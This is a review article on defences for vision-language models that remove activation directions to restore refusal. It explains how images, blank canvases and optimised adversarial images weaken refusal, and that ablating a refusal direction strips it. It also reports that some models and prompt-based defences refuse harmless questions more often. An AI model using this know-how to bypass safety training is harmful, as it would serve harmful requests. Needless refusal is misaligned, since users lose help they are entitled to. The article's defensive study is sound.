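# Removing harmful directions from vision-language model activations: effects on refusal and on ordinary question answering

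## How images weaken refusal, and what it means to remove a direction

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but many will answer a request that comes with an image even though they refuse the same request as plain text. Further training on harmful image prompts can narrow this gap, but it takes a lot of data and computing. Since 2024, several groups have tried a method that needs less of both and leaves the trained model unchanged. They take the vectors of numbers that the model computes while processing a prompt (its activations), find a direction associated with the failure to refuse, and remove it while the model runs.

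Such an edit is useful only if the model goes back to refusing harmful requests and still answers harmless questions about images as well as before. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026), the widest comparison so far, covers three such edits and one written instruction on five models. None of the four methods was best on both measures for every model.

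### From picture to tokens

A language model turns each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector called an embedding. To accept an image, it needs vectors of the same kind made from pixels. Most open vision-language models have three parts, which *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) calls the visual module, the connector and the textual module. The visual module is an image encoder, and the connector is a small network that maps the encoder's output into the language model's embedding space. The textual module is usually an off-the-shelf language model that has already had safety training.

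LLaVA, an open model that appears in nearly all the work on this subject, is a simple example. The original design, in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single matrix as the connector; later versions use a small multi-layer network. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes how LLaVA processes a picture. The model crops the picture to a square, cuts it into 576 patches and passes them through the image encoder CLIP, which returns one vector per patch. The connector maps each of these to a vector as long as a word embedding. The model then puts the 576 visual tokens before the text tokens and processes them all as one sequence. The overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) calls these tokens "visual words", and they usually outnumber the words in the question.

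LLaVA is trained in two stages, according to *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025). The first trains only the connector, on pictures with matching text. The second trains the connector and the language model together on triples of image, question and answer. Both stages are designed to teach the model to understand pictures, not to refuse. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish "adapted" models like LLaVA, in which developers add an encoder to a finished language model, from natively multimodal ones. In all ten models they studied, which included both types, visual and text tokens pass through the same stream of computation.

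That stream is where the edits happen. Each token has a place in the sequence, its token position, and at each position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. It starts out as the token's embedding. A stack of layers then adds to it, one layer after another. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the step at layer $l$ and token position $i$ as

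$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\left(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\right), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\left(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\right).$$

The attention term (Attn) brings in information from position $i$ and the positions before it. The MLP term applies a small network to the vector at position $i$ alone. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token. An activation is the vector $x_i^{(l)}$ for one token at one layer. In the five models of Yin and colleagues, each activation contains between 1,536 and 5,120 numbers.

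Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a researcher can also add or subtract a vector there, and later layers will work from the altered result. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can draw on the whole prompt, including both the image and the question. Much of this work therefore reads activations at that token.

### What refusal training does, and how an image gets past it

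A language model learns a lot of harmful information from its general training text. Developers then fine-tune it on sample answers and on human preferences between answers, so that it helps with ordinary requests and declines harmful ones. Fine-tuning does not delete the harmful information, so some inputs, called jailbreaks, can still get the model to answer harmful requests.

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the ShiftDC defence, gives a simple example. The model refuses a text question that asks how to make a dangerous object. When the object's name is replaced with "this product" and a picture of the object is attached, the request means the same thing, but the text is no longer objectionable and the model answers. According to Gong and colleagues, this kind of failure happens because the connector places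 a picture close enough to the matching words for the model to understand it, but the model hasn't been trained to refuse the picture as it would refuse the words.

Zou and colleagues take their figure for the size of the effect from *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023). On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the average attack success rate, meaning the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer, was 44.55% with text alone and 72.91% when a picture carried the key phrase. The rise averaged 28.36 points but varied widely across the 13 scenarios. For illegal activity, the rate went from 21.27% to 80.41%. In the three scenarios that ask for legal, financial or health advice, the text-only rate was already between 86% and 93%, so it had little room to grow. Pictures from an image generator barely moved the average (to 45.16%), whereas pictures of the key phrase written out raised it to 72.15%.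 So for this model, almost all of the increase came from harmful words that it read in the image.

Zou and colleagues argue that the model answers because it misjudges the request. They trained a classifier to tell harmful from harmless prompts by their text-only activations. When they applied it to prompts with images, it labelled about 70% of the harmful ones as safe. On this account, the image pushes the activation towards those of harmless requests. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) object that the example changes both the wording and the picture, so nobody can tell which change made the model answer. They kept the harmful text unchanged and only added images. Even a blank image raised the jailbreak rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by about 28 points on the HADES test set. The harmful answers often included safety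 warnings, and the activations of harmless, refused and answered prompts formed three separate groups. They conclude that the model recognises the harm but still fails to refuse.

The second study is a cleaner test of the image's own effect because it keeps the words fixed. Most importantly for a defence, the two groups agree that adding an image to a prompt changes its activation (the image shift) and that part of this change is relevant to refusal. They disagree about which part, and therefore about which direction to remove. Video models show something similar. In *V-DEAL* (2026), harmful footage with a harmless question usually produced activations less aligned with refusal than an openly harmful text question did.

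Images do not always weaken refusal. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, attached the same blank canvas to every prompt and got opposite results from different models. Attack success on Pixtral-12B rose from 48% to 81%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B also became much less safe. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B hardly changed. Three commercial models became stricter, and their refusal rates on harmless questions that touch on sensitive subjects rose by 23 to 51 percentage points.

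Newer models also refuse more reliably when the request itself is openly harmful. Five of the ten that Li and colleagues tested refused more than 90% of such requests whatever the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was an exception, with its refusal rate falling from 90.7% to 76.9% when a harmful image was added, while Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with any image. These results probably overstate how well the models resist, because the requests were chosen from those that models reliably refuse as text. When the harm was only in the picture and the text neutrally asked for the steps of the activity shown, refusal rates ranged from 10.4% to 93.4% across models. Images can therefore weaken refusal, but how much depends heavily on the model. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Pixtral-12B, the two models whose refusals a blank canvas weakened most, are among the five that Yin and colleagues compared.

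### Directions, and how to remove one

The usual way to find a direction is a difference in means. Take two sets of prompts, A and B, record the activations at the same layer and token position, average each set, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_B \rVert}.$$

Dividing by the length makes $r$ a unit vector, which points from the average of B towards the average of A. The method relies on the widely held hypothesis that language models represent many concepts as directions in activation space. For any activation $h$, the dot product $h \cdot r$ measures how far $h$ extends along $r$. Removing the direction by projection means subtracting exactly that much:

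$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\, r.$$

In two dimensions, with $r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (5, 0)$, the dot product is 3, and removing $r$ from $h$ gives $h' = (3.2, -2.4)$, which has a dot product of zero with $r$. In an activation of 4,096 numbers, the 4,095 dimensions at right angles to $r$ stay the same. This is the main reason to hope that the model's other abilities survive, though later layers may have used the removed part for something else. Researchers call this operation ablation, and use the same word for a variant that subtracts a fixed amount, $h' = h - c\,r$, regardless of $h$.

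The idea of removing a direction comes from work on text-only models. Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and found that a single direction controlled refusal in each. They computed it as the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, but refusal rates fell sharply when the direction was removed. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga. Removing it mostly had little effect on scores on three general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. That test includes questions on conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to the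 subjects that models refuse. The same team found that a text-only jailbreak worked in one small model by suppressing this direction. Images may do something similar.

They presented the result as proof that such a direction exists, but left open what it represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. Later research, reviewed in *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), has found several independent safety directions within a single model. Images may involve more of these directions than text does. When Li and colleagues removed increasing numbers of directions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing five produced nearly all of the measured effect on harmful text, but the effect on harmful images kept growing up to 50. The total effect on text was only about five points, so this comparison is suggestive at best.

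### Why removal can destroy refusal or restore it

Removing a direction can reduce or restore refusal, depending on which direction is subtracted. Arditi and colleagues removed a direction that refusal depends on, so the model stopped refusing. The image defences restore refusal by removing a different direction, one that weakens it.

Suppose a line through activation space has refusal at its positive end. In this invented example, the activation for a harmful plain-text request sits at +5, and the model refuses. Adding an image shifts the activation by −4 to +1, and the model answers. Projection removal in the style of Arditi and colleagues sets the activation's whole component along this line to zero, which removes the remaining refusal signal. An image defence subtracts only the shift, which returns the activation to its text-only value (1 − (−4) = 5).

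In symbols, let $h_T$ be the activation for the text alone, $h$ the activation with the image, and $\Delta h = h - h_T$ the image shift. The edit

$$h' = h - (\Delta h \cdot r)\, r$$

gives $h' \cdot r = h_T \cdot r$, so along $r$ the image has no effect any more, while everything else that it contributed stays. Zou and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both use edits of this form, with different directions. Reversing $r$ makes no difference here, or in the full projection, because $r$ appears twice in each formula and the two minus signs cancel. It makes a great deal of difference when the edit subtracts a set amount $c\,r$, as the edits in the comparison by Yin and colleagues do. With $r$ the wrong way round, such an edit pushes the model further from refusal.

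Similar names can refer to directions that point opposite ways. The "refusal direction" of Arditi and colleagues runs from harmless to harmful prompts, while the safety direction in ShiftDC runs from harmful to harmless. Yin and colleagues also test a "refusal direction", but they subtract it to restore refusal, so it presumably points away from refusal. They don't give the order of subtraction used to define the direction, but they report that it points partly the same way as the average image shift in all 15 combinations of model and layer, which fits that reading.

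### Two meanings of "position"

Yin and colleagues use "position" to mean a place in activation space, rather than its usual meaning in language models, a token's place in the sequence. Their "positional shift" is the image shift $\Delta h$, the distance and direction that a prompt's activation moves when an image is added to the text. Their "positional ablation" (ABL_POS) subtracts the average direction of that shift. They don't state which token the edit applies to.

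*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses "position" in both senses at once when it plots the "last-prompt-token position on the refusal direction". The chart shows a coordinate measured at the last token of the prompt, on a scale where 0 is the average harmless prompt and 1 is the average harmful one. In one model, safety training moved harmful requests to locate things in a picture from 0.08 to 0.49 on that scale, with both values measured at that same token.

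### The test sets

Eight collections of prompts recur in this research. Four measure whether a model refuses, and four whether it can still answer harmless questions.

| Test set | Contents | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| FigStep | 500 harmful questions on ten topics, which the model sees as pictures of text beside a harmless-looking written prompt | Refusal |
| HADES | Harmful requests with generated pictures, pictures of harmful keywords, or both; one variant uses images optimised to cause a jailbreak | Refusal |
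| JailBreakV | About 28,000 jailbreak prompts with images, many of them carried over from attacks on text-only models | Refusal |
| MM-SafetyBench | 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, with three pictures for each question | Refusal, or caution on legal, financial and health advice |
| MMBench | 2,974 questions on what an image shows and what follows from it | A choice among lettered options |
| ScienceQA | School science questions, some with a picture | A choice among options |
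| MME | 2,374 questions, two to an image; a stricter score counts an image only if both answers are right | Yes or no |
| MM-Vet | 218 questions about images | Free text, which GPT-4 grades from 0 to 1 |

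## Estimating the direction to remove

Each of these defences estimates its direction by comparing two sets of activations, so the direction reflects whatever differs between the sets. Yin and colleagues compare prompts with and without a harmless image, and an older method, CMRM, does the same with a blank image. ShiftDC compares harmless text with harmful text. JRS-Rem, from Wei and colleagues, compares the harmful prompts that the model answered and those it refused. These choices reflect a disagreement about what goes wrong inside the model when an image bypasses refusal.

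### The average effect of an image

Yin and colleagues start from prompts in the four refusal test sets that a model refuses as plain text. For each prompt $x$ they measure the image shift $\Delta h(x)$ that a harmless image causes, then average over prompts and scale the result to length 1:

$$r_{\text{shift}} = \frac{\sum_x \Delta h(x)}{\lVert \sum_x \Delta h(x) \rVert}.$$

They do this at an early, a middle and a late layer of each of five models, which gives 15 directions. They reason that any image changes the activation in much the same way, because most of the change comes from the presence of an image rather than from what it shows. If that common change weakens refusal, subtracting it should restore refusal.

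For each model and layer, Yin and colleagues took the 100 to 194 prompts from attack sets that the model refused as text. They computed the direction from half of these (50 to 97 prompts), which takes minutes on one GPU, and used the other half for testing. They note that the method needs no jailbreak examples, because the images are harmless. The direction therefore describes how a harmless image shifts a request that the model would otherwise refuse, and an image might shift an ordinary question differently.

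The method can work only if different prompts shift in similar directions. Similarity is usually measured by the cosine, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, 130 individual shifts had an average cosine of 0.68 with their mean direction. Two unrelated directions would typically have a cosine of about ±0.01.

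In all 15 cases, every prompt had a positive cosine with the mean. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because vectors tend to have positive cosines with their own average. The researchers don't report whether they left each prompt out of the mean they compared it with. If they included it, almost all of 130 random vectors would also have positive cosines, near 0.09. The figure of 0.68 is far above that, so the prompts do share a common direction.

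CMRM (Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation) uses nearly the same idea and is almost two years older. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) measured the shift with a blank or corrupted image, which has no content and so should show only the effect of having an image at all. On VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful text requests with harmless photos, a blank image was enough to produce most of the rise in unsafe answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the requests as text alone, 56.9% with a blank image and 61.5% with the original photo.

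They model the activation for a prompt with an image as an ideal activation $h^*$ plus some multiple $\alpha$ of the blank-image shift. Rearranging gives the edit:

$$h^* = h_{\text{image}} - \alpha\,(h_{\text{blank}} - h_{\text{text}}).$$

When $\alpha = 1$ and the image is blank, $h_{\text{image}} = h_{\text{blank}}$, so the edit returns exactly the text-only activation. If the image is a photo, the edit returns $h_{\text{text}} + (h_{\text{image}} - h_{\text{blank}})$, which is the text-only activation plus whatever the photo adds beyond a blank image. CMRM is supposed to remove the harm done by the image in this way while keeping what the image shows.

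CMRM comes in two versions. The per-input version computes the blank-image shift for every request, which requires extra passes through the model. The per-dataset version estimates one direction for each layer in advance, using calibration data from a fifth of VLSafe, a fifth of a set of jailbreak prompts paired with photos, and some harmless questions about images. The direction is the first principal component of the differences between text-only and blank-image activations, which is the line along which those differences vary most.

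The published description of the per-dataset version leaves two steps unclear. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which would remove the shift common to all prompts, and Liu, Shang and colleagues don't say whether they skipped that step. Their formulas are also inconsistent about the sign, since one adds $h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{blank}}$ to the activation and another subtracts it. In their plots the edited activations move towards the text-only ones, so the code presumably uses the correct sign.

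### A direction from harmful and harmless text

Zou and colleagues object that the shift also carries what the picture shows, and that a defence should leave this part alone. ShiftDC therefore removes only the part of the shift that lies along a safety direction, which they compute from text:

$$s = \mu_{\text{harmless text}} - \mu_{\text{harmful text}}.$$

The harmful set consists of 160 requests from MM-SafetyBench, and the harmless set consists of 160 from LLaVA-Instruct-80k, part of LLaVA's training data. In the harmful set, only the picture contains the harm, so deleting the picture would also delete the harm. The model therefore describes each picture in words, and the text version is the request plus this caption.

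ShiftDC uses the same method when the defence runs. For each new prompt, the model first writes a caption of the image. ShiftDC then subtracts the last-token activation for the request with the caption from the one for the request with the image, which gives that input's own shift, $m = h_{\text{image}} - h_{\text{caption}}$. It then subtracts the part of $m$ along $s$, using the formula given earlier for removing a shift.

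The caption makes this a fairer comparison than a simple deletion, because both versions of the prompt describe roughly the same thing. However, the edit then depends on what the caption includes. If the caption leaves out the harmful detail, the text version looks harmless too, and the edit has little to remove.

Zou and colleagues also left five of MM-SafetyBench's 13 scenarios out of the calibration data: political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice. Models answer most of these requests even as plain text, so their activations don't differ clearly from those for harmless text. The defence is meant to reactivate refusal behaviour that the language model already has, and Zou and colleagues don't expect it to help where there is none.

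Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) also take directions from text in *VLM-GUARD*, but they extract several at once. They sampled 64 harmful and 64 harmless "how to" questions, subtracted the harmless activations from the harmful ones, and used singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the differences. One formula in the paper removes these directions from the activation. Experiments by Arditi and colleagues suggest that this would weaken refusal, since the directions separate harmful from harmless text. A later formula strengthens the activation along the same directions whenever a prompt looks harmful. Only this second operation fits the paper's stated aim of making the model refuse more.

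### A direction from refused and answered prompts

Wei and colleagues record the last-token activations at every layer for 50 HADES prompts that the model answered and 50 that it refused. The jailbreak direction $d$ is the mean activation for the answered prompts minus the mean for the refused ones.

All 100 prompts are openly harmful and include images, so the contrast leaves out the differences between harmful and harmless requests and between text and images. The researchers labeled the answers using a list of refusal phrases and two safety classifiers, and kept a prompt only if all three agreed. Ten random draws of 50 and 50 gave directions close to the one from the full data set.

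For a new prompt, JRS-Rem computes the image shift by comparing the model's activations with those for the same text without the image. It needs no caption because the harmful content is in the text. It then subtracts the component of the shift along $d$ if that component is large enough relative to the whole shift.

A weakness of this contrast is that the refused and answered prompts are different requests. Without a defence, LLaVA-1.5-7B answers roughly three-quarters or more of the HADES prompts, so the refused ones may be the most blatant, and $d$ might partly reflect that. An experiment by Wei and colleagues reduces this worry. They took harmful prompts that LLaVA-1.5-7B had refused and added a vector along $d$ to their activations, leaving the text and image unchanged. The model then answered between 67.7% and 80.1% of them, depending on the size of the vector. With a random vector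 of the same size, it answered at most 1.6%. This shows that $d$ strongly affects whether this model refuses, though it may also reflect other differences between the prompts.

They also found that the content of the picture matters, which CMRM deliberately leaves out by using a blank image. They covered HADES pictures with different amounts of noise and measured how far the image shift extended along $d$. The shift extended further and the attack succeeded more often when the harmful picture was clearer, and also when the picture matched the request more closely.

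Another defence, NullSteer, from *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026), uses almost the same contrast. Its direction is the mean difference between activations for image-and-text inputs that the model refuses and activations for those it complies with.

ASTRA starts from a different kind of attack, in which software adjusts an image's pixels until the image causes a jailbreak. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2024) made 16 such images in *Steering Away from Harm*. For each image, they hid random sets of visual tokens and fitted a linear model to estimate how much each token raises the probability of an answer beginning with "Sure". They then subtracted the activation with the highest-scoring tokens hidden from the activation with the full image, and averaged the differences over the 16 images to get the direction. The user's question was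 empty in both cases, so the direction doesn't depend on the wording of any request.

Wang and colleagues justify this approach by arguing that directions from text don't work well on image attacks, but their own results suggest that some partly do. On Qwen2-VL, against their weakest attack, a direction computed from pairs of text refusals and answers cut the attack success rate from 67.3% to 29.1%. A direction from text jailbreaks left it at 68.2%, and ASTRA reduced it to 6.1%.

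### Does the model miss the harm, or fail to refuse it?

Zou et al. and Wei et al. chose different contrasts because they disagree about whether the model misjudges the request or recognises the harm but still doesn't refuse.

The main evidence that the model misjudges the request comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. Zou and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful from harmless requests. When captions replaced the pictures, so that the input was all text, the probes were right about 90% of the time at the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. On the same requests with pictures, they were right about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The test set was small, with 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in three picture formats each, but a 25-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers also made versions of the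 harmless prompts with writing in the picture, so a probe couldn't succeed merely by detecting writing.

They also compared the image shift with the safety direction, which points from harmful to harmless text. The average shift had a cosine similarity with this direction above 0.7 for attacks that succeeded and below 0.2 for attacks that failed. Even blank images produced a shift with a positive cosine similarity.

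This second result fits either explanation. In the text data, the model refuses most of the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones. The safety direction therefore mixes whether a request is harmless with whether the model will answer it. A shift along this direction could mean that the model has misjudged the request, or only that it has become less likely to refuse.

In text-only models, the directions for harmfulness and refusal can differ. *HARC* (2026) computed both directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B and found that the cosine between them changes from layer to layer. In the Llama model, they diverge most in the late layers. The paper hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction whether or not the harmfulness signal is still present, which is close to what Wei and colleagues propose for images.

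The first of Wei and colleagues' two main pieces of evidence is that the activations of harmless prompts, refused harmful prompts and answered harmful prompts form three separate groups. When they reduced the activations of LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 19 to two dimensions, the first dimension separated harmless prompts from harmful ones, and the second separated refused prompts from answered ones. Probes trained to classify prompts into the three groups were almost perfect in the middle and deep layers, and two other models gave similar results.

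This is good evidence that the model still encodes the difference between these harmful and harmless prompts when an image is present, but weaker evidence that it encodes harmfulness itself. The harmless prompts came from LLaVA's training data, and the harmful ones came from HADES and MM-SafetyBench, which have their own phrasing and often include text in the image. A probe could therefore separate the two groups by style alone. Style is a less likely explanation for the split between refused and answered prompts, because both groups came from the same attack sets.

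Their other evidence is that many harmful answers contain safety warnings. In one example, the model gives steps for hacking into a device and then adds that hacking is illegal. They counted such warnings by searching for a list of phrases. Some of these, such as "illegal" and "unethical", are fairly specific, but others, such as "please note that" and "it is important to note", are common in ordinary advice. They give no count for answers to harmless questions, so the share of harmful answers with real warnings could be a good deal lower than the share in the chart. A warning at the end of an answer also doesn't prove that the model detected the harm when it processed the prompt, because the warning may be a response to the harmful text the model had just written.

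Much of the disagreement comes from the data. Zou and colleagues use harmful prompts in which only the picture conveys the harm, so the model must understand the picture and connect it to a neutral question. Wei and colleagues base their argument on prompts that state the harm in words. They object that changing the words confuses the comparison. They also argue that a picture can show a bomb, but that many harms, such as fraud or a violation of privacy, are difficult to infer from a picture alone.

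That is a fair criticism of using such prompts to explain all image jailbreaks, but it doesn't show that Zou and colleagues are wrong about the prompts they studied. A model that can't tell from a picture that a request concerns fraud has missed the harm.

Results from other groups suggest that both failures occur. Li and colleagues found that refusal depends mainly on the text of the question. With a neutral question and a natural picture of the harm, refusal rates fell as low as 10%. When the picture contained the harmful request as writing, they were between 61% and 100%. We would expect this difference if models sometimes miss harm that is shown but not written out. But missed harm can't explain every failure. When a harmful picture got Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer an openly harmful request, the answer mentioned the picture first in about half of the cases, as though the model were treating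 the request as a question about an image.

For video models, *V-DEAL* concludes that weak understanding of the footage doesn't fully explain the failures, and that when a model does recognise a risk, the resulting refusal signal is probably too weak. This supports Wei and colleagues even when the harm is only in the visual input.

Their explanation is better supported for requests whose wording is harmful. When the harm is only in the picture, the evidence doesn't yet favor either explanation. A useful test would be to train their three-way probe on prompts with the same neutral wording, so that only the picture determines whether the request is harmful.

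The jailbreak direction may still be useful both when the harm is in the words and when it is only in the picture. In both cases, Wei and colleagues found that projecting activations onto it separated answered from refused prompts well, with an AUC above 0.85 in the middle and deep layers. The AUC is the chance that a random answered prompt scores higher than a random refused one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

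### How the directions relate to one another

Yin and colleagues also computed the average image shift using jailbreak images instead of harmless ones. The two averages pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities from 0.75 (Pixtral-12B at layer 10) to 0.99 (LLaVA-1.5-7B at layer 8). Yin and colleagues conclude that this direction mainly reflects the presence of an image, and that jailbreak images differ in how far they push the activation along it. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, jailbreak images did produce larger shifts than harmless ones.

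To test this on all 15 model-layer pairs, they tried to tell jailbreak images from harmless ones with a single number, either the activation's coordinate along the shared direction or the length of the component perpendicular to it. The coordinate did better in 12 of the 15 pairs, with an average AUC of 0.66 against 0.59. So the coordinate does carry more of the difference, but an AUC of 0.66 is only modestly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing, and in two pairs the coordinate scored below 0.5.

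Probes that used the whole activation did far better, with an average AUC of 0.988. Removing the shared direction first changed the AUC by no more than 0.007, so almost all the information that separates jailbreak from harmless images remains after this removal. These results contradict Yin and colleagues' own claim that the signal lies along the shared direction and not at right angles to it. They had compared the coordinate with only the length of the rest of the activation, which ignores where the rest points. A cosine of 0.95 still leaves an angle of about 18 degrees between the two averages, and images can differ in thousands of other dimensions of the activation.

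None of this shows which direction restores refusal best. Yin and colleagues warn that the best direction for detecting an attack may not be the best one to remove. *Compositional Unalignment* gives several examples in its review of earlier research. In one study, differences in means were the best method for detection, but other methods were better for steering. In another, directions derived from probes had no effect on behaviour, including refusal.

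The image shift also overlaps with a refusal direction computed from text. Yin and colleagues computed this direction by contrasting text prompts that the model refused with text prompts that it answered, and found an average cosine of 0.35 with the image shift, ranging from 0.17 to 0.65 across the 15 pairs. They suggest that the two overlap because both contrasts measure a change from refusing to answering, produced by changing the request in one case and adding an image in the other.

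They give the odds of 15 positive cosines by chance as about 1 in 33,000, but this treats three layers of the same model as independent, which they aren't. For five independent models, the odds would be 1 in 32. The overlap is still hard to doubt, because the cosines are 15 to 25 times larger than random directions would produce. But it is limited, since squaring 0.35 gives about 0.12. On average, only around 12% of the squared length of one direction lies along the other, so removing one leaves most of the other in place.

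Written instructions affect the activations differently from either direction. Yin and colleagues told LLaVA-1.5-7B to ignore the image and measured the effect at layer 16. The instruction increased the activation's distance from its text-only value from 20.1 to 22.3, and a more emphatic instruction increased it to 24.1, so neither cancelled the image shift. The shift's cosine similarity with the average image shift also fell, from 0.62 to 0.45 with the first instruction and 0.37 with the second. Zou and colleagues studied AdaShield, which adds a prompt asking the model to check the image and the request for harm. The prompt moved activations towards the harmful side at most layers, even for harmless requests, which may explain why such prompts also cause models to decline harmless questions.

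### Published methods and their "-like" versions

Yin and colleagues include directions called "CMRM-like" and "ShiftDC-like" in their comparison. They say that these reproduce the published directions without the surrounding training steps, a contrastive classifier for CMRM and an optimisation for ShiftDC. The original papers describe no such steps and present both methods as training-free. More importantly, the "-like" directions differ from the published ones.

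| Method | Direction in the comparison by Yin and colleagues | Direction in the original paper |
|---|---|---|
| CMRM | Average difference between refused and answered text prompts | Shift caused by a blank or corrupted image, per input or per dataset |
| ShiftDC | Average shift for jailbreak images minus average shift for harmless images | Average harmless text minus average harmful text; each input's own shift projected onto it |

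The published CMRM is much closer to ABL_POS, the edit that Yin and colleagues propose, than to "CMRM-like". CMRM and ABL_POS both measure how an activation changes when an image with no harmful content is added to the text. They differ in the image (blank or merely harmless), in how they combine the shifts, and in the size and number of the edits. So when ABL_POS does better than "CMRM-like", an image-based direction outperforms a text-based one. If anything, this supports the basic idea of the published CMRM rather than counting against it.

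The accuracy results also cast doubt on "CMRM-like". On harmless multiple-choice questions, it and ABL_POS have identical accuracy for every model and layer, on both question sets. This would be unlikely for two directions with an average cosine of 0.35, so the accuracy runs may have used one direction for both.

"ShiftDC-like" differs more fundamentally from ShiftDC. ShiftDC gets its direction from text, without contrasting jailbreak images with harmless ones, and removes whatever part of an input's shift lies along that direction. ShiftDC-like needs jailbreak images for calibration and targets what they add beyond harmless images. Yin and colleagues write the two averages as unit vectors. If they subtracted them in that form, the result would be nearly perpendicular to the shift that both kinds of image share (about 99 degrees when the cosine between the averages is 0.95), so the edit would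 leave that shift nearly untouched. Yet on average ShiftDC-like restored refusal about as well as ABL_POS did, which is another reason to doubt that the shared direction contains everything that matters.

Yin and colleagues leave VLM-Guard out of their comparison because, they say, it relies on a trained discriminator whose weights nobody has released. But the method in the paper they cite has no trained discriminator, and it computes its directions from 128 text questions using a matrix decomposition. Yin and colleagues may have confused VLM-Guard with *VLMGuard* (2024), a separate paper that trains a classifier to detect malicious prompts.

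Yin and colleagues' comparison is therefore best read as a test of four edits that they defined themselves and applied at equal size: the average image shift, a text refusal direction, a jailbreak-specific direction and a random direction. Wei and colleagues are a better source on the published methods. They followed the originals in rebuilding CMRM in its per-input version with a blank image, and ShiftDC with captions and 160 prompts of each kind. However, they were testing these methods as rivals to their own, and they used LLaVA-1.5-7B to write the captions, whereas Zou and colleagues had each model describe the images itself.

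## Choosing the token position and the layer

Once a defence has a direction, it must choose which tokens and layers to edit. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, so the 576 visual tokens of one picture alone have more than 18,000 activations, and an edit could change any of them. ShiftDC, CMRM and JRS-Rem all edit only the last token in the prompt. They differ more in how many layers they edit, and the results suggest that the choice of layer matters a good deal.

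### What an edit can reach

Information moves between tokens only through attention. At each layer, the model turns every token's activation into a key and a value. To update a later token, it uses the keys to weight the earlier tokens and adds in a weighted mix of their values. The model stores the prompt's keys and values and reuses them for every token it generates, so it processes the prompt only once.

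An edit to one token at one layer therefore carries forward through that token's residual stream and changes the keys and values that later tokens attend to at higher layers. It can't affect earlier tokens or undo the transfer of information between tokens at lower layers.

| Tokens edited | What the edit changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The choice of the first output token, and a small part of what later output tokens read | The stored keys and values of the image and the question |
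| All prompt tokens | Everything that output tokens read from the prompt above the edited layer | Whatever the tokens exchanged at lower layers |
| Image tokens | What the question and the answer can read from the image above the edited layer | Image information that the question took in at lower layers |
| Generated tokens | The choice of every output token after the first | The stored prompt, and the choice of the first output token |
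| All tokens | Every activation at the edited layer | Whatever the tokens exchanged at lower layers |

Editing only the last prompt token leaves the image tokens unchanged. This should help with harmless questions, because the model can still use the image tokens to identify a colour or read a word as it writes its answer. But the model also attends to these unedited tokens each time it generates a new token, which could lead it back towards answering a harmful request, so the edit has to work mainly through its effect on the first few words of the response.

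Applying the edit once seems to be enough for short answers. Wei and colleagues apply JRS-Rem only when the model is about to choose its first output token, then let it write up to 128 tokens. When they judged the whole answer, attack success for LLaVA-1.5-7B on HADES prompts with both kinds of picture fell from 84.9% to 12.4%. The edit's effect therefore usually lasted for the whole answer, though in a longer answer the image would have more chances to make the model comply. Many attackers also target the opening words. To test an attacker who knows the defence, Wei and colleagues optimised an image patch to make ten agreeable openings more likely.

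Editing only the generated tokens would not affect the first output token, because the model chooses that token from the last prompt token's activation. A test that measures refusal only at the first output step would therefore show no effect.

The image shift also limits where an edit makes sense. It is defined only for tokens that appear in the prompt both with and without the image, which excludes the image tokens. Text before the image has a shift of exactly zero because it can't attend to what follows. That leaves the text after the image, where the last token is the natural choice because it can attend to the whole prompt. A researcher could still subtract the average shift from the image tokens, but that vector was measured at a different kind of token.

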